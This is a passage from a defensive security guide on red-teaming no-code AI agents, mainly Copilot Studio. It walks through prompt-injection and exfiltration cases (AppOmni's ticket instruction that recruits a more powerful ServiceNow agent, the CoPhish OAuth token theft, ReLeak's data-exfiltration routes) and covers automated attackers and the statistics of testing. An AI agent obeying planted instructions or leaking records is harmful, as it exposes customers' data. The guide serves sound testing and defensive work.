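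Each employee who can use the agent and has access to the same 600 records gets the same 39,400 extra records through it, so adding these figures up across the support team would count the same records many times. The number of employees still matters, because an attacker who steals any one of their passwords also gets the agent's access. For a stranger who writes to the inbox, the excess is all 40,000 records, or 39,999 if the stranger is a customer entitled to see their own.

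The maker's account sets the upper limit on what an agent can reach. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at BeyondTrust, said in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that an agent's "effective reach is the maker's reach". That is a sensible first assumption, but the agent's tools can narrow its reach. For example, the support-desk maker may also be able to open a payroll system that the agent's customer lookup can't query. The team should also count excess read and edit access separately. If an employee may read 600 records and edit none, but the agent has a tool that can edit all 40,000, the excess edit access is 40,000 records.

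### A test with two accounts

The maker of an agent can't tell by trying it out whether it looks up data with the maker's permissions or the user's. The maker is entitled to see everything the maker's account returns, so every answer looks correct. The red team needs two test accounts of different rank, both with permission to use the agent, and a copy of the agent that looks up data through a test account with access as broad as the maker's.

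1. Put a canary in an invented customer record that the senior account can open and the junior account can't.
2. Sign in to the database directly with each account and confirm that only the senior one opens the record.
3. Ask the agent for the record as the senior user.
4. Ask the same question as the junior user, in another browser and a new conversation.
5. Read both transcripts to see whether the lookup ran and what it returned.

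| Senior user receives the canary | Junior user receives the canary | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent gives the junior user excess access |
| Yes | No | The database refused the lookup, or the model didn't attempt it |
| No | No | The lookup isn't working, so the test shows nothing about permissions |
| No | Yes | The testers mixed up the accounts, or the model answered inconsistently, so they should repeat the test |

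The company wants the agent to answer the account that has access and refuse the junior account, but testers need to check the transcript to see why it refused. If the lookup ran on the junior account and the database returned an error, the permissions work. If the model declined to run the lookup, a differently worded question might succeed, so the testers can rephrase the request until the lookup runs or they reach the agreed message limit.

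A request to sign in suggests that a tool uses the user's credentials. According to Microsoft, an agent that needs those credentials asks for them, but it may reuse an existing sign-in, for example from Teams, so the lack of a prompt doesn't prove that the tool runs with its maker's credentials. The prompt can also block a test. In a 2025 post on the blog It Ain't Boring, a maker described adding an MCP server to an agent, which then kept asking for a connection that already existed. The maker traced this to the tool being set to use end-user credentials. A tester stuck at that point would get two "no" results and might mistake them for good security.

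The team should repeat the test for every tool, since each has its own credential setting. MCP tools need particular care because, as Sestier (2026) points out in *The Best MCP Gateways for Copilot Studio in 2026*, the setting controls only who signs in to the MCP server. The server might accept the junior user's sign-in and then query a contracts database through one powerful shared account. Copilot Studio would correctly show end-user credentials, but the canary would still reach the junior user. Sestier's company, StackOne, sells a product that addresses this gap, but any team can check for it with the two accounts.

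### Users who never sign in

To test an agent with a public page, the team asks it for the canary a third time from a signed-out browser. Microsoft lists the demo website among the channels where tools can't use the visitor's own credentials. If a tool that needs an account works there, it must be using credentials that somebody stored in advance, probably the maker's.

Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* tells makers to set up a channel with sign-in before they choose their own credentials for a connector. Pluto Security found that anonymous visitors could use nearly everything, which is a reason to test whether they can reach such a tool rather than assume that sign-in stops them. Microsoft also warns about agents that ask for sign-in only on demand, so the team should make its request both before and after signing in.

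The support desk's customers are similarly anonymous. They send an email, so the agent has no user whose credentials it could request. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* still listed the maker's account as the only option for a trigger's connection in June 2026. Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* described triggers that run with an end user's credentials, but Microsoft's own list of planned features did not include them in June. Even if Microsoft adds them, they would suit an agent that handles an employee's own mailbox better than one that serves strangers.

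### Which account a tool uses by default

Researchers and Microsoft disagree about which account a new tool uses by default. BeyondTrust reports that Copilot Studio often preselects the maker's credentials, and Maxwell-Stewart described them as "the default". Microsoft says tools normally start with end-user credentials, though its article on misconfigurations is inconsistent about this.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "default", which can refer to an administrator's setting or a tool's. The administrator's setting determines which credentials makers may choose, and by default it allows both their own and the user's. A tool's setting determines which of the two is already selected when a maker adds the tool. Neither setting shows which one makers actually use. Obsidian Security's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Studio Agents* (2026) describes agents that "typically run on the creator's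 credentials", which could be true even if every tool started with the user's credentials selected.

The evidence for each kind of tool is clearer, though none of it is newer than June 2026.

| Part of the agent | Account selected at first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made connector | End user's | Microsoft's instructions for connectors |
| MCP server | End user's | Microsoft's documentation of January 2026, as cited by Sestier; It Ain't Boring's experience in November 2025 |
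| Computer use, which operates a Windows machine | Maker's | Microsoft's preview documentation of April 2026 |
| Event trigger | Maker's, with no alternative | Microsoft's instructions of June 2026 |
| Power Automate flow, an automated sequence of steps | Unclear | Microsoft's page on the administrator's setting covers flows but gives no default |

On balance, the evidence points to end-user credentials for connectors and MCP servers. BeyondTrust's article is undated and doesn't list the tools it means, so it may describe an earlier version of the product or tools such as computer use. The computer-use entry may also be out of date, since the feature left preview on 7 May 2026. In April, Microsoft warned that anyone using a shared agent with this default "can act with the original author's access on the configured machine". That access could be broad, because the tool can operate any website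 or application on the machine unless the maker restricts it.

A company can find out in a few minutes which credentials new agents in its tenant use by default. Someone with an ordinary maker's account adds one tool of each kind to an empty agent and records the date and the credentials selected for each tool. Makers may have changed this setting in existing agents, so a reviewer still has to read the record of each tool those agents use.

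### What administrators can change

Administrators can forbid maker credentials in an environment. Microsoft released this control as a preview in September 2025, and itelio's copy of a Microsoft notice dates its general release to 25 August 2026. It is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, every tool of every agent in the environment switches to end-user credentials, and agents that run without a user stop working. The support-desk agent would fail when its next email arrived. A company that wants the control should first list its event-triggered agents and move any it needs into an environment where the control is off.

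Microsoft also planned a narrower control that stops makers from sharing agents that use unsafe credentials, such as the maker's own. It was due in preview on 24 July 2026, according to itelio. This control might have caught the support-desk agent when its maker shared it with colleagues in Teams, but an agent that only reads an inbox may never be shared. These dates were announced in advance, so a blue team should check that both controls exist in its tenant before relying on them.

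The support desk would do better to give the agent its own account. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that lets administrators give agents their own identities in Dataverse and assign security roles to them. If the customer records are in Dataverse, the company could limit the agent's role to the 2,000 customers with open orders. The excess would then fall from 39,400 to 1,400 for an employee whose 600 records are among them, and from 40,000 to 2,000 for a stranger. The agent would still be a confused deputy, though it could expose fewer records, and it would still need a limit that ties each lookup to the sender.

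### When the user has more access than the attacker

An agent that runs on end-user credentials gives its user no extra access, but it may still follow instructions that someone else wrote. Suppose the head of support, who can open all 40,000 records, uses such an agent, and a junior employee who can open only 600 hides an instruction in a customer's notes. If the agent reads the notes for the head and follows the instruction, it acts with the head's access, and the junior employee can use it to reach another 39,400 records.

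This is a second-order prompt injection. The attacker stores text where they are allowed to write, and it takes effect when someone with more access has an agent read it. ForcedLeak worked the same way, since the planted sales lead did nothing until an employee asked about it.

The security company AppOmni demonstrated the attack on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for support tickets, in a study that The Hacker News (2025) covered in November of that year. ServiceNow's AI agents, sold as Now Assist, can ask each other for help without a maker connecting them. Three defaults made this possible at the time:

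- Both language models that a customer could choose as the default supported the discovery of other agents.
- Agents published to the same chat channel joined the same team automatically.
- ServiceNow marked every agent as discoverable when its maker published it.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of SaaS security research, placed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised support tickets and was fairly harmless. The other could read, create and update records in many tables. Costello then created a low-ranking user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. Using that account, Costello submitted a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the contents of a second, restricted ticket into the first one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do this itself.

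When the administrator ran the categorising agent on the ticket, it recruited the more powerful agent, which copied the restricted text. The low-ranking user then opened their own ticket and read the text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator's role and to email records out.

The agents used the administrator's permissions. By default, Now Assist agents run with the access of the person who started the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text. The database's rules worked correctly, because the administrator was allowed to read the restricted ticket. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. By contrast, Costello's *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)* presents a broken sign-in check in ServiceNow as a vulnerability.

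AppOmni recommends running tools that can change records or send email in supervised mode, in which the user approves each action. It also recommends that administrators keep the property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` at its default of false, because setting it to true makes an agent run all its tools unsupervised if any one of them is unsupervised. Finally, it recommends limiting each team of agents to those needed for one task, so that an agent that reads tickets from strangers can't call on one that edits records.

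Separating agents into teams is probably the most dependable of these defences, because it limits the damage to what one team's agents can do, even if the model obeys the attacker and nobody is paying attention. Supervised mode would have helped Costello's administrator, who had asked for a ticket to be categorised and would have seen an unexpected request to edit it. But an administrator who approves dozens of requests a day might approve that one without reading it. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors for such attacks, doesn't report how many attempts failed, so its study shows that the attack was possible in 2025 but not how reliably it worked.

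A red team can reproduce the attack safely by reversing the two-account test. The junior account writes a canary instruction into a record it is allowed to edit, and the senior account asks the agent an ordinary question about that record. The testers then check whether the restricted canary appears anywhere the junior account can read. If it does, they repeat the test with the other agents disconnected. If the attack then fails, it depends on the grouping, and separating the agents should stop it. The same test applies to connected agents in Copilot Studio, where a colleague may have attached an agent whose tools run on yet another person's account.

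### CoPhish and requests for new access

An attacker can also use an agent to trick a victim into granting new access. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) describes how an attacker can build a Copilot Studio agent for this purpose and send people a link to it. The link opens a page at a real Microsoft address that resembles Microsoft's own Copilot.

The attack abuses OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your email or calendar. If the user agrees, the app receives a token, a digital pass that lets it act within the permissions the user accepted. The app never sees a password. In Datadog's demonstration, the attack went as follows:

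1. The victim opened the agent's demo page and clicked its "Login" button.
2. The button led to a genuine Microsoft screen, where an application controlled by the attacker asked for permissions.
3. The victim accepted, received a code from a Microsoft website and typed it into the chat, which is a normal part of signing in to such agents.
4. A step that the attacker had added to the agent's sign-in topic sent the token to the attacker's server.

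In the last step, Microsoft's servers sent the token to the attacker, so the victim's network showed no connection to the attacker. The victim saw no sign of this step and could go on chatting. Copilot Studio supplied only the domain and the login flow. The attack relied on a deceptive request for consent, a trick that is older than no-code agents and works without them.

Microsoft has gradually made such requests harder to exploit. In 2020 it introduced a setting that stops users from approving unverified applications from outside their organisation. In July 2025 it changed the default policy so that ordinary users could no longer grant an application access to all their SharePoint sites and files. Users could still grant access to their email, chats, calendars and OneNote notebooks to an application registered inside the company's own tenant. An attacker with one stolen account could register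 such an application, because tenant members can do so by default. Microsoft then announced another change for late October 2025, which Datadog expected to close all these gaps except the one for OneNote.

Administrators who manage applications remain exposed because the policy doesn't apply to them. An attacker with no access to the company can ask them for any permission that an application can use on a person's behalf. Datadog therefore recommends setting a stricter consent policy than Microsoft's default, blocking ordinary users from registering applications, and warning these administrators that Microsoft won't stop them from approving a dangerous request.

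A red team can check these protections without deceiving anyone, so the test complies with Microsoft's ban on phishing. The team signs in with an ordinary test account and tries to register a harmless application. It then requests permission to read the account's email, followed by access to the account's OneNote notebooks. A refusal shows that the policy covers that permission. The team can repeat the requests with a test account that holds the Application Administrator role to see what an attacker could get from a real administrator. Afterwards, the testers should delete the application and any permissions they granted it.

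The settings review described earlier can find a malicious agent of this kind inside the company. Datadog's agent, for example, used a manually configured sign-in method, and its sign-in topic contained a web request that the standard topic doesn't have. But an attacker can also target the company's staff with an agent built in the attacker's own tenant, which won't appear in any of the company's inventories. The consent policy protects ordinary users in both cases, so it is worth checking before searching for malicious agents.

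## How many attempts does a test need, and what can automation add?

In the two-account test, the model may refuse a lookup in one conversation and run it in the next. Results can vary this way in any test that depends on the model's choices, so a red team has to repeat each attack and count how often it works. Software can send the hundreds of messages this takes and vary their wording, but it misjudges some replies, so people still have to check its results.

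### Why one failed attack proves little

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent's plans vary too. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in open-source agents. Its software wrote requests that told an agent which tools to use and in what order, and the agent followed that order in only 27 per cent of runs. After the software repaired the requests, the agent followed the order in 95 per cent of runs. These requests contained no attack. When a planted instruction fails once, the agent may never have reached the tool that the attack needed.

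The wording of an attack also matters. The same researchers took 100 weaknesses that their software had confirmed and repeated one attack five times on each. The attacks worked in 18 per cent of the 500 trials. When the researchers tried five different versions of each attack instead, 89 per cent of the trials succeeded. The comparison is biased towards variation, because the software had needed varied attacks to find most of these weaknesses. Even so, a team that sends the same email 30 times learns little about the other emails an attacker could write.

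An agent can also change while its settings stay the same. Microsoft can update a filter, as it did after Zenity's report in 2025, or change the default model. A test result therefore needs to include the date, the model and the harness.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attack's stated goal. If 300 planted emails produce six replies that contain another customer's canary, the rate is 2 per cent. The team has to state the goal so that it can use a canary to check it, such as "the marker from customer B's record arrives in the mail sink in a reply to customer A".

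Each goal needs its own count of successes. Suppose the team sends the support-desk copy 30 emails that each ask for three things. The agent adds the invented code to 12 replies, includes another customer's record in two, and never writes to a third address. The success rates are 40, 7 and 0 per cent, and a report that gave only one of these rates would mislead the head of support.

Published attack success rates often measure the share of scenarios broken within a set number of attempts, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) counts a scenario as broken if at least one of the first *k* attempts succeeds. By that measure, an attack that works in 5 per cent of independent attempts would break more than 99 per cent of scenarios within 100 attempts. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts each attacker had before they can compare two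 published rates.

### What a run of failures allows

Suppose the red team sends 30 planted emails and the canary never comes back. If the attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The team looks for the highest rate at which such a run would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

At 95 per cent confidence, the attack could still work in up to about 9.5 per cent of emails. Dividing three by the number of tries gives nearly the same figure. The last column of the table shows the chance that an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once at that rate, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^200, where p is the success rate per try.

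| Independent tries, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 200 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | More than 99% |
| 300 | 1% | About 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 18% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be zero. But 200 emails spread over a month would hardly stand out in a busy support inbox, so 300 failed attempts give little reassurance if a single success exposes thousands of records.

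A single successful attack gives only a rough estimate of how often the attack works. One leak in 30 tries is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 17 per cent. One leaked record is reason enough to repair the agent, so the company doesn't need a better estimate before it acts.

Testing four routes with two kinds of wording, 300 times per combination, takes 2,400 messages, which may exceed the limit the team agreed with the company. It makes sense to use most of the messages on the route that leads to the worst outcome. Limits that the model can't influence need far fewer tests. If the maker has tied the recipient field to the sender's address, a handful of emails can confirm that the setting works, because no wording should change it.

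### Attackers who learn from refusals

The calculations above assume the attempts are independent, meaning each has the same chance of success and none affects the next. An attacker who reads each reply and adjusts the next email breaks that assumption, usually to their advantage.

Researchers at the security company Varonis hacked Microsoft's Copilot assistant by repeatedly asking it questions. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Copilot explained why it declined each request, and the explanations helped the researchers map its defences. They eventually obtained a link that made Copilot leak data once someone clicked it. Microsoft has since patched the flaw, which Varonis named CoSnitch. An agent that explains its refusals in detail may help an attacker in the same way.

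*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured the advantage of learning from earlier attempts, using two attacking models at OpenAI that had the same number of tries against a target. One made separate attempts, while the other made them in sequence and could see how the target had responded. The second succeeded more often, and its lead was larger when both had more tries. An attacker who learns from the target's responses could therefore exceed the 87 per cent in the table.

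The benefit of adapting an attack depends on the target. Damianakis and Psounis ran attackers on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, a fixed, well-known injection broke 10 per cent of the scenarios, and the strongest adaptive attacker broke 84 per cent. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed injection broke four of 97 scenarios and the best adaptive attacker broke six. The paper reports a success rate 20 to 50 per cent higher than that of rival attackers on Haiku, but that is a difference of one or two scenarios.

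An adaptive attacker can still overlook a technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, but only 36 per cent when the attacker had to use one particular technique throughout. Their tool works through a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 broader techniques. Against Qwen, it succeeded with 31 of the 34, while no rival managed more than 22. But one of those rivals succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as their tool, so a high success rate doesn't show that an attacker has tried every technique.

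For the support desk, the team would learn more from 300 emails built in 30 different ways than from 300 copies of one email. If all of them fail, the 1 per cent limit applies to that mixture of emails. A single technique could still work much more often, since the team has tried each one only ten times.

### Connecting an automated tester

An automated tester needs a way to talk to the agent. Palo Alto Networks' *(For Agent Only) Microsoft Copilot Studio Connection Method* and Akto's *Red Team Copilot Studio via Direct OAuth Login* describe similar steps for two commercial products:

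1. Publish the agent, because Akto can't test a draft.
2. Register an application in Entra and give it permission to call Copilot Studio agents on behalf of a signed-in user.
3. Copy the agent's environment ID and schema name from its settings, so that the tester calls the right agent.
4. Sign in through Microsoft's login page. Akto then keeps a token that stays valid for 90 days.
5. In Palo Alto Networks' product, enter the agent's rate limit and the error codes for excessive or blocked requests.

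The fourth step needs a person because, according to Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft's interface doesn't let an application sign in on its own. The tester then acts for whoever signed in, so the team should use the junior test account. Signing in as an administrator would show how the agent treats administrators. The tester also needs to recognize the error codes, because mistaking a rate-limit message for a refusal would make the agent look safer than it is. Afterwards, the team should delete the application and its secret.

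Both products send their attacks through the chat interface, so they wouldn't set off the support desk's email trigger. To test attacks by email, the team needs its own script that emails the copy's inbox and reads the mail sink.

To write suitable attacks, the software needs information about the agent's purpose. Akto uses a description that the team types in, while Palo Alto Networks can send an AI agent to question the target about its purpose and abilities. More advanced tools work in a loop. In AutoPI, one model writes an injection, the software runs the target once, and a program checks whether the attack reached its goal. In its refinement phase, a second model reads the record of a failed attempt and classifies the reason, for example that the target treated the text as data. The first model uses that reason to write a new version.

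This loop can be slow on Copilot Studio, which stores transcripts only after about 30 minutes. A tester that waited for each transcript before trying again would need almost three days for 133 attempts. The agent's email reply arrives much sooner and is usually enough to guide the next attempt.

### How the scoring goes wrong

The simplest scorer searches each reply for the canary. It can report a false success, because Copilot Studio's security notice describes the blocked attack and might repeat the canary. It can also miss a real success, for example if the agent puts an altered form of the data in a link or sends the data in a separate email. Searching the mail sink for the canary, then checking who would have received each message, avoids many of these errors.

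When the goal has no fixed marker, the software usually asks another language model to judge the reply, and that model can also be wrong. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, the automated scoring recorded one success, but a person who inspected it found that the attack had failed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) repeats the advice to combine several judges.

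Small scorer error rates matter when real successes are rare. If a scorer wrongly reports success in 2 per cent of failed attempts, 300 attempts against an agent that never leaks produce about six false alarms, and a person can read those transcripts in an hour. Missed successes are harder to find among the hundreds of apparent failures. If the scorer misses one real success in five, 300 clean results are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The team can estimate the share of successes the scorer misses by mixing in replies that it knows contain a leak and counting how many the scorer fails to flag.

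### What PyRIT covers

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, is Microsoft's free software for automated red teaming. It sends prompts to a model, holds conversations that escalate over several turns, and scores and stores the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), written with OWASP's AI Exchange project, compares PyRIT with the threats agents face.

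| Threat | Coverage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts a false claim to a higher role | Covered | The team has to write the prompts and scoring rules |
| An attacker gradually changes the agent's goal | Covered | PyRIT judges what the agent writes |
| False memories | Covered | PyRIT sees only the agent's replies |
| Tool misuse | Partly covered | PyRIT can't observe the tool calls themselves |
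| Changes over long periods | Partly covered | PyRIT doesn't detect gradual drift |
| Changes in the agent's internal state | Not covered | The team needs to connect other software |
| Attacks across several agents | Not covered | PyRIT tests one target at a time |

The limits in the third and fourth rows matter most for a no-code agent. The support-desk agent could refuse in its reply even though it had emailed the record elsewhere, and PyRIT alone would score this as a refusal. The agent could also claim to have sent an email that it never sent. The entry for false memories also overstates the coverage, because the sample test only tells the model about instructions it supposedly received earlier and doesn't plant anything in a document or stored memory that the agent reads later.

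The report's sample test plan sends only 20 prompts for each threat, which is too few to show that the attack success rate is below its 5 per cent target. Its example results for tool misuse show no successes in 20 attempts, which still allows a true rate of about 14 per cent. Supporting a claim of less than 5 per cent would take 59 failed attempts in a row. The plan also counts unclear answers separately, but its scorer records only "yes" or "no" for whether the model refused, so somebody has to pick out the unclear ones by hand.

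PyRIT is still useful for sending prompts in bulk and recording them. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that connecting it to agents takes considerable engineering work. A team that does this work should also have the script check the mail sink, so that the score reflects what the agent did.

### Weaknesses that need several tools

Testing one tool at a time can miss a leak like the support desk's, which needs both the lookup and the email tool.

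ChainFuzzer looks for such combinations in agents whose source code is available. It finds tools that can do something dangerous, such as run a command, and works backwards to the tools that could supply their input. It then writes a request that makes the agent use these tools in sequence, and accepts the request only if it works five times in a row. Finally, it inserts an attack, varies it if the model refuses, and checks whether the harmful effect actually occurred.

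Wu and colleagues ran it on 20 popular open-source projects with 998 tools, including the visual builder Langflow. It confirmed 365 weaknesses in 19 of the projects, and 302 of these weaknesses needed more than one tool to exploit. In 140 cases the attack came through outside content such as a web page, and in the rest a malicious user typed it. Testing took an average of 3.4 hours per project. Most of the weaknesses are classic software flaws, such as running an attacker's commands, so the figures don't show how often an agent built from approved connectors leaks data.

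Like AgentFlow and AgentLens, ChainFuzzer needs source code, so it can't run on a Copilot Studio agent. A red team can still work in the same order. It would start with each tool that sends or changes something, list the tools that could supply that tool's inputs, and check that the agent completes the whole chain on an ordinary request before attacking it.

### AI agents as red teamers

In 2026, several groups reported AI systems that run much of a red-team exercise. OpenAI trained its attacking model, GPT-Red, against many defending models at once. Wallace and colleagues compared it with people on scenarios from a prompt injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors when it had to write each attack without testing it first. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did best.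 The researchers note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new one and sell it just as cheaply, and cancel another customer's order. A red team can likewise practise on a copy of the support-desk agent, but it would need the owner's agreement for every action on the live one.

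Damianakis and Psounis know of no public code for GPT-Red. They have released the code for AutoPI, which needs no training and no access to the target's inner workings. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes PIMiner, a similar system tested against models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. PIMiner builds a library of attack strategies, but when Damianakis and Psounis ran it against Haiku 5.5, it broke only five of the 97 scenarios. Such tools will probably find weaknesses in a poorly defended agent quickly, but few successful attacks do not prove that an agent is safe.

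### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The work came from Cato AI Labs, part of the network security company Cato Networks, which also sells AI red teaming. Some of the team had found EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in the same product. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, looking for emails that would make Copilot retrieve confidential information and send it out.

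The wording of the email decided whether the attack worked. Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement, according to Cato's report as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. The researchers then needed a way to get the data out, and found three:

- Copilot put the data into the web address of an image, and Microsoft's search service Bing fetched that address from the attacker's server.
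- Copilot created a document containing such an address, and a Microsoft background service opened it.
- Copilot ran code that contacted the attacker's server directly, although Microsoft meant to isolate the code from the internet.

Copilot only had to process the email while handling an ordinary request; the employee didn't have to open it, click a link or approve anything. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Cato notified Microsoft of the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and that Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knows of no customer whose data attackers stole this way.

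The news reports don't include the number of prompts that the AI agents tried or the share that worked. They also don't make clear how much of each chain the AI agents found and how much the researchers worked out themselves. Automation clearly helped, but the case is weak evidence that it could have found the chains without the researchers.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a ready-made assistant that Microsoft configures, not an agent that a maker built in Copilot Studio, so its three flaws don't show that the support-desk agent has the same ways for data to get out. Copilot also uses the employee's permissions, while the support-desk agent's lookup uses the maker's. The attacker's first step is easier against the support-desk agent, because an incoming email starts it without a request from an employee.

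The method carries over better than the exploits do. Cato's result is another reason to use canaries that read like ordinary business text as well as ones that read like orders. The red team can also put a unique web address for a server it controls in the text the agent reads. If the server receives a request, the team knows some part of the system opened the address, even if nobody clicked it. The team should repeat this with every kind of output the agent can produce, including documents and images.

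### When to test again

The team should test again after any change that could affect the result, including the maker's own edits, a new orchestrator or harness, a reworded MCP tool description and a vendor's patch. A test of Microsoft 365 Copilot in early September 2026 would have found exits that were closed by December. A model change can also bring new weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks written for one model didn't always work on another, so a clean result on the old orchestrator is weak evidence about the new one. Microsoft may change its filters without notice, so a small monthly test is also sensible.

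A small saved set of emails makes this practical. It should include attacks that worked before, a few that failed, and several ordinary questions to check that a repair hasn't stopped the agent from answering customers. The team should also write some new attacks each time.

The number of attempts a retest needs depends on how often the attack succeeded before the repair. Suppose an attack succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts before the maker changed a setting. If the change did nothing, ten attempts in a row would fail only 0.6 per cent of the time, so ten failed emails are enough to show that something has improved. They don't show that the attack has stopped working, because ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of 26 per cent. An attack that succeeded 2 per cent of the time would fail ten times in a row in 82 per cent of retests even without a repair, and the team would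 need about 150 failures in a row to show that the rate had dropped.

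## Which logs show what an agent did?

When the support-desk agent leaks customer B's record in a reply to customer A, the team has to find out which email caused the leak, which tools ran and whose account opened the record. Microsoft spreads this information over several logs, and an investigator usually needs at least two of them. The tables below compare seven sources for Copilot Studio agents. Most of the details date from 2026, and Microsoft changes them often.

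| Source | What it records | What it misses | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataverse transcripts | Messages, the orchestrator's plan, tool calls and often its stated reasoning | Some answers drawn from SharePoint, and everything in developer environments | Yes |
| Computer Use screenshots | Images of the screen while the agent operates a website or program | Anything between two images, and password characters that the browser hides | Yes, once an administrator turns on Computer Use |
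| Microsoft 365 audit events | Changes to agents, and the fact that a signed-in user talked to one | Message text, anonymous users and some channels | Yes |
| Application Insights, a monitoring service in Azure | Messages, errors, response times and the topics that ran | The orchestrator's plan, knowledge searches and how the session ended | No |
| Entra sign-in logs | Sign-ins by people, programs and agents | What happened after the sign-in | Yes |
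| Graph activity logs | Requests to Microsoft Graph | Conversations, and requests that don't go through Graph | No, an administrator has to export them |
| Defender data | Snapshots of agents' settings | Conversations | No |

| Source | Delay | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataverse transcripts | About 30 minutes after the conversation ends | 30 days, unless an administrator changes the deletion job | Administrators, support and service roles, and makers with a special viewer role |
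| Computer Use screenshots | Time it in a test | 7 days according to Microsoft, no limit according to Pluto Security | Administrators, System Customizers and service roles |
| Microsoft 365 audit events | Allow 24 hours | 180 days, longer with some licences | Staff with access to the audit search in Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal |
| Application Insights | Almost none | Set in Azure | Anyone with at least the Reader role on the Azure resource |
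| Entra sign-in logs | Time it in a test | Depends on the Entra licence | Reports Reader and higher roles |
| Graph activity logs | Time it in a test | Set wherever the company stores the export | Anyone who can open that store |
| Defender data | At least 30 minutes after setup | Depends on the company's settings | Security staff with access to Defender |

To time a delay, a tester does one harmless thing at a known moment and notes when the record appears.

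According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio writes no transcripts in Dataverse developer environments, so a red team that builds its copy of the agent there will have none to read after the exercise. On the same page, Microsoft says transcripts leave out answers that use SharePoint as a knowledge source. *Open the Hood*, Microsoft's guide to reading transcripts, limits this to answers that refer to documents containing sensitive data. In either case, the missing answers may be the ones an investigator most needs. If the agent replies by email, the mail sink captures these answers during a test.

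Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about whether makers can read transcripts. It says that makers can view and download transcripts by default for agents they can access, but also that the Environment Maker role doesn't give access automatically. To open the Dataverse table itself, makers need the Bot Transcript Viewer role, which only an administrator can grant. Testers can check what applies in a particular tenant by signing in with an ordinary maker's account.

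### Reading a transcript

A transcript is one record in a Dataverse table. Its Content field holds the conversation as a list of activities, each with a time, a type such as "message" or "event", and often a value type, which labels the kind of information that follows. The "from" field is 0 for activities from the agent and 1 for those from the user.

An investigator should first search for three value types that Pluto found in its transcripts. DynamicPlanReceived marks when the orchestrator's plan arrives, DynamicPlanStepTriggered marks each step it takes, and DynamicPlanFinished marks the end. The table of common value types in Microsoft's *Download conversation transcripts in Power Apps* includes none of them, so an investigator can easily read a transcript as a plain chat and miss the events that explain what the agent did.

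Suppose the support-desk maker has added a prompt that sorts emails by subject and runs on its own model. Customer A writes to ask about a parcel, and the email also mentions an order that belongs to customer B. In simplified form, the invented transcript might contain this:

```yaml
- time: 09:14:02
  valueType: DynamicPlanReceived
  steps: [Sort email, Customer lookup, Customer lookup, Send email]
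- time: 09:14:03
  valueType: DynamicPlanStepTriggered
  tool: Sort email
  modelName: gpt-41-mini-2025-04-14
  thought: "I should find out what kind of request this is."
- time: 09:14:05
  valueType: DynamicPlanStepTriggered
  tool: Customer lookup
  input: customer A
  thought: "The sender asks about a parcel, so I need their record."
- time: 09:14:06
  valueType: DynamicPlanStepTriggered
  tool: Customer lookup
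  input: customer B
  thought: "The email mentions a related order for customer B.
    I need that record to give a complete answer."
- time: 09:14:09
  valueType: DynamicPlanStepTriggered
  tool: Send email
  input: customer A's address
  thought: "I have both records and can reply."
- time: 09:14:10
  valueType: DynamicPlanFinished
```

The investigator can trace the leak by reading this log backwards. The outgoing email went to customer A, and the step before it opened customer B's record. Customer B is first mentioned in the incoming email, so the leak began there. The model name belongs to the sorting prompt. Pluto Security found model names on steps that ran a prompt. The name identifies the model that handled that step, not the one that drew up the plan.

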